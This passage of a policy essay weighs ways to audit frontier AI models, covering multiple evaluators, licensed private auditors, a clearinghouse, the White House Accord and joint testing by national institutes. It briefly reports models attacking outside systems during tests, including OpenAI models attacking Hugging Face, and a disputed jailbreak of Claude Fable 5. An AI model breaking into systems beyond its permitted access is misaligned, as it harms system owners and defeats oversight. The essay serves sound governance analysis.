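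A lawyer who has read the secret file can't discuss it with the developer's engineers, so they may miss a technical error. The judge would need an independent expert who could examine both the evidence and the model. CAISI has the right skills, but its staff work for the commerce secretary, so it would be an awkward choice in a case about one of his orders. The law could instead let the judge choose from a list of outside specialists who already have clearances and have no financial ties to the developer or its competitors.

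## Sharing the testing with private auditors and foreign institutes

A judge who wants an expert from outside the Commerce Department can only find one if other organisations know how to test frontier models. Members of Congress, journalists and customers who doubt an official account need those organisations too. If several evaluators with different funders can test a model, officials who hide a bad result risk someone else publishing it, and officials who exaggerate a danger risk being publicly contradicted.

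### How much a second or third evaluator helps

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each evaluator has a 70 percent chance of finding and reporting it. In the other 30 percent of cases, the evaluator misses the flaw or someone persuades it to keep quiet. If three evaluators work independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent.

More evaluators also produce more false alarms, and an official looking for a pretext to restrict a model needs only one. If each of the three evaluators has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling a harmless model dangerous, at least one will do so 27 percent of the time.

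| | A real flaw comes to light | A harmless model looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 10% |
| Three evaluators, one report is enough | 97% | 27% |
| Three evaluators, two must agree | 78% | 3% |

Any evaluator should therefore be free to publish its findings alone, but officials should need two evaluators to agree before they restrict a model, except in an emergency.

These figures assume that nothing can defeat all three evaluators at once. If in one case out of five the developer gives them all a version that hides the flaw, they will find the flaw at most 80 percent of the time, however many evaluators there are. The same limit applies if one official can silence them all.

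### Equal access, separate money and real expertise

Any competent team can repeat a test on a model with public weights, but if the weights are private, the developer decides who can test the model. A university that can only use the public product can't check a result that CAISI got from a version with weaker safeguards. To repeat the test, even a team with the right version needs about as much time and computing power as the first team had.

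Evaluators that look separate may also depend on the same people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing testing groups too close to the big developers. Critics have singled out METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

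A testing firm can instead be too close to the government. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen gets nearly all its revenue from the US government, so it might be less willing to contradict a cabinet secretary than a developer.

Expertise may be the hardest condition to meet. In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, the education company's founder, Paul Roetzer, guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers and doubts that any would leave a developer to audit one. He is too pessimistic, since Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had just left for METR. But every such move creates a tie between the auditor and a company it may have to examine. Testing methods are another weak point. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier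 AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of testing them.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

Dean Ball proposed a market of private evaluators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shortly before he joined the Trump administration. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose whether to join the scheme. A body would check that a developer met a higher standard of care than the law now requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could still sue the criminal but normally not the developer.

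The private bodies would compete on price, methods and technical standards, so developers would presumably pick one and pay it. If a body found serious faults, it could withhold its certificate, and the developer would lose its protection from lawsuits but could still release its models. Officials who wanted to block a model for political reasons would gain little from the scheme, because they would have no release decision to influence.

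The scheme has two weaknesses. A developer that can choose its examiner has a reason to choose a lenient one, so Ball adds safeguards against a "race to the bottom" and has the government oversee the private bodies. The protection from lawsuits also removes a check that doesn't depend on officials, since a victim who sues can force a company to hand over internal documents that no auditor asked for.

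Under the draft Great American AI Act, the largest developers would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI but could ignore the auditor's recommendations, as Transformer explained. A bad report would matter only if directors, customers or officials saw it and cared.

Some states have moved faster than Congress. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a new Illinois law requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and the publication of results. California will convene working groups to write standards for auditors and will require anyone offering AI audits to register with the state. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The coalition campaigns for such laws and helped with some of these. The Illinois law is the most useful to outsiders because it covers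 publication, but the federal draft could override it.

### Auditing the company instead of approving each model

Many proposed laws apply to models above a certain size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why such a threshold soon fails to cover the models it was meant to cover. The month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power after the user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly below the threshold.

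The computing power used to train a model is also hard to measure. A training run may fail halfway and restart, or one model may produce the data that trains another. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing power used for the failed run or for producing the data, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Auditors could then check what a test of one model can't reveal, such as how the company protects its secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still include tests of models as part of this wider examination.

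Ball developed the idea in a June 2026 essay, "What Should Be Done", which SmarterX summarised. He was about to join OpenAI but said the views were his own. Under his proposal, federal law would require developers to publish safety plans, as some states already do. Private auditors would check whether each company followed its plan and how it controlled the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, and would not review models itself.

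This design gives officials no point at which they can hold up a release. It also ends the uncertainty that Ball complained about in June, when no developer knew what it had to do to get a model cleared. But a company could comply by promising little in its safety plan, so the law would need to set a minimum for the plans.

A company audit would also have been of limited help in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether one bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and a yearly check of the company's procedures wouldn't have answered that. Someone had to test the model within days. Company audits therefore seem best as an addition to the work of CAISI and AISI, since they could cover the everyday conduct that government testers rarely see.

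The effect of a bad report would depend on the law behind the safety plans. California's current law lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own plan. The publicity would probably hurt a company with billions in revenue more than the penalty would.

### A clearinghouse to choose and pay the auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that joined would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors so that developers could not choose their own.

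The Gujarat experiment supports separating the auditor from the client in this way, although it tested several changes together. American finance offers a more discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to another agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted it. Few of the companies that would have to accept neutral assignment support it, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

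Another problem with the AI proposal is that joining is optional, so a developer that fears a strict auditor can stay out or leave after its first bad report. Congress could make membership compulsory, or offer Ball's protection from lawsuits only to companies that accept the auditor they are given. The second option looks more realistic in the current Congress and would also fix the main fault in Ball's scheme.

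With so few competent firms, the clearinghouse might have little choice about which auditor to assign. If it had accredited four auditors and two had recently worked for the developer, it would have to pick one of the other two, and the developer could probably guess which.

Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened the independence of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, and the president could probably dismiss its head. An official who controlled the clearinghouse could send a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another. Assigning auditors by a published lottery would make this much harder. None of the proposal's four recommendations gives the clearinghouse power over a model, so the worst it could do is produce a slanted report.

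### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry
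- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text allows for later laws.

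It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

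Each company picks its own auditor and, barring some unannounced arrangement, pays for the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out in November that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. So two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately, and the December commitments don't close it.

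The January standards won't close that gap either, because they cover the companies' controls and not the auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should monitor models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". The emphasis on break-ins is understandable after a year in which several companies' models attacked outside systems during tests. The statement calls the standards "internal", so each company may be able to write its own.

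Under these deadlines, the auditors will start work up to a month before the standards exist, so a company may ask its new auditor to help write them. Desai warned about this situation, where an auditor judges controls it helped to design. She also described how a narrow assignment can mislead customers. If an auditor checks only a chatbot's filters and reports that they work, customers might take this as approval of the whole system.

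A bad report goes to the board committee, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board. The announced commitments don't require a company to show the report to CAISI or the public, so these auditors can't yet contradict a government that misrepresents a model. The auditors also give officials little help in censoring a model. A company that wants good relations with the White House might avoid an auditor that officials distrust, though there is no evidence yet that any company has.

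The table compares who controls the auditors in each arrangement.

| | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | What can follow a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's 2025 proposal | The developer, presumably | The developer, from authorised bodies | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer | The developer, from auditors licensed by CAISI | Advice that the developer may ignore |
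| Ball's 2026 essay | Not settled | Not settled, but the government certifies auditors | Depends on the law behind the safety plans |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that join, through fees | The clearinghouse | No power over the model |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Action by the company's own board |

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using as his example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers, is funded by their fees, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from a federal law that requires most brokers to join and from oversight by a government agency. Without a similar law, an AI body would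 depend on the goodwill of three or four members that could leave.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Foreign institutes have an advantage over private auditors because no developer hires them and another country's government pays them. AISI and CAISI signed an agreement in April 2024 to share research and test models together, and they have since published joint reports on three models. The agreement isn't legally binding, and Transformer judged that the British side had done more under it.

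A joint report is weaker evidence than two separate ones. When institutes write together, each can ask the other to soften a sentence, and readers can't tell whether the institutes disagreed. They could instead test separately and record their results before comparing them.

A wider group of governments first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the network's work on methods and omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

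The network has run several joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, to see whether the models' safeguards worked as well as in English. In the third, they tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

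These exercises make it easier for one country to repeat another's test, because the institutes learn which details to record. But they have mostly used models that were already public. The network can't demand access to a secret model or order anyone to act, and China isn't a member.

### Whether a foreign finding can restrain a government

Aviation offers an encouraging example. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in five months, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it saw no reason to ground the plane. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Foreign regulators had made the FAA's position very hard to defend, and they could also act on their own judgment by closing their airspace.

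Foreigners have a harder time stopping a government that wants to act. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The expert inspectors' finding was correct and public, but it mainly affected how people later judged the war.

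The Fable case looks more like the second example. According to Anthropic, AISI was among the testers that had found no universal jailbreak, but the White House acted anyway. AISI did not publicly dispute the decision. Britain relies on American intelligence and wants investment from American AI companies, and a public quarrel over one company's model would have put both at risk.

The order could also have shut out the foreign testers, because it covered all foreigners and most of AISI's staff are not American. An ally's institute may therefore lose access just when its opinion would be most useful. The US government could avoid this by exempting partner institutes from any such order in advance.

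Foreign institutes are more useful when a government stops its own evaluators from publishing. When American officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June, AISI's findings still appeared in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their models. The EU's AI Office could go further, because it can legally demand access. But the Commission has not yet evaluated an American model under these powers. The US president, who has threatened consequences over EU fines, would probably dismiss a critical report as protectionism, though his opponents in Congress and the developer's lawyers could still use it.

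### Auditors who need to please their clients

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The Transparency Coalition cites this as proof that auditors have a lot to lose, but it is at least as good an argument against relying on private auditors. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work, and Andersen's reputation suffered only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

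Competition can make this worse. An auditor who spends three months on a model will charge more than one who spends two weeks, and a client who only wants a certificate will prefer the cheaper offer. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes this point about the accord and argues that a credible market also has to protect careful auditors from careless rivals. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI auditors need at least the same ban.

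### Licences as a new way to apply pressure

A government that can't change a private auditor's report may be able to threaten the auditor's licence. This would be less visible than blocking a model, because few people would notice if a small testing firm's licence wasn't renewed. To keep their licences, auditors might soften criticism of companies that officials favour, or look harder for faults in those that officials dislike.

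The danger is greatest if nobody may evaluate a model without a licence. California's ban on unregistered audits could have this effect if officials interpret "audit" broadly enough to include a university's tests. A better law would require a licence only for audits that the law demands, and let anyone do other tests and publish the results. It should also list the grounds for withdrawing a licence and let the auditor appeal to a court before losing it.

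### Cost and leaks

Three full evaluations cost about three times as much as one and require the same few experts. They may not fit into the 30 days the government gets under the June order. The expense would hurt smaller developers most, which is a good reason to limit compulsory audits to the largest companies.

A second team could rerun only a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with their readings, plus any test whose result might lead to a restriction. If the first team knows that some tests will be rerun but not which ones, it has a reason to be careful with all of them.

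Leaks are a stronger reason to keep the number of evaluators small. Someone who stole the weights of a dangerous model, or got into a version without safeguards, could do more harm than most test results could prevent. If each evaluator had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among five evaluators would be almost 10 percent.

Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave. The developer could then watch the tests and learn the questions, unless it agreed to turn off its logging, as the EU's rules can require. For the most dangerous models, two or three well-protected evaluators with different funders would be safer than a large market of auditors. These could include a national institute, a foreign institute and a private auditor that the developer didn't choose.
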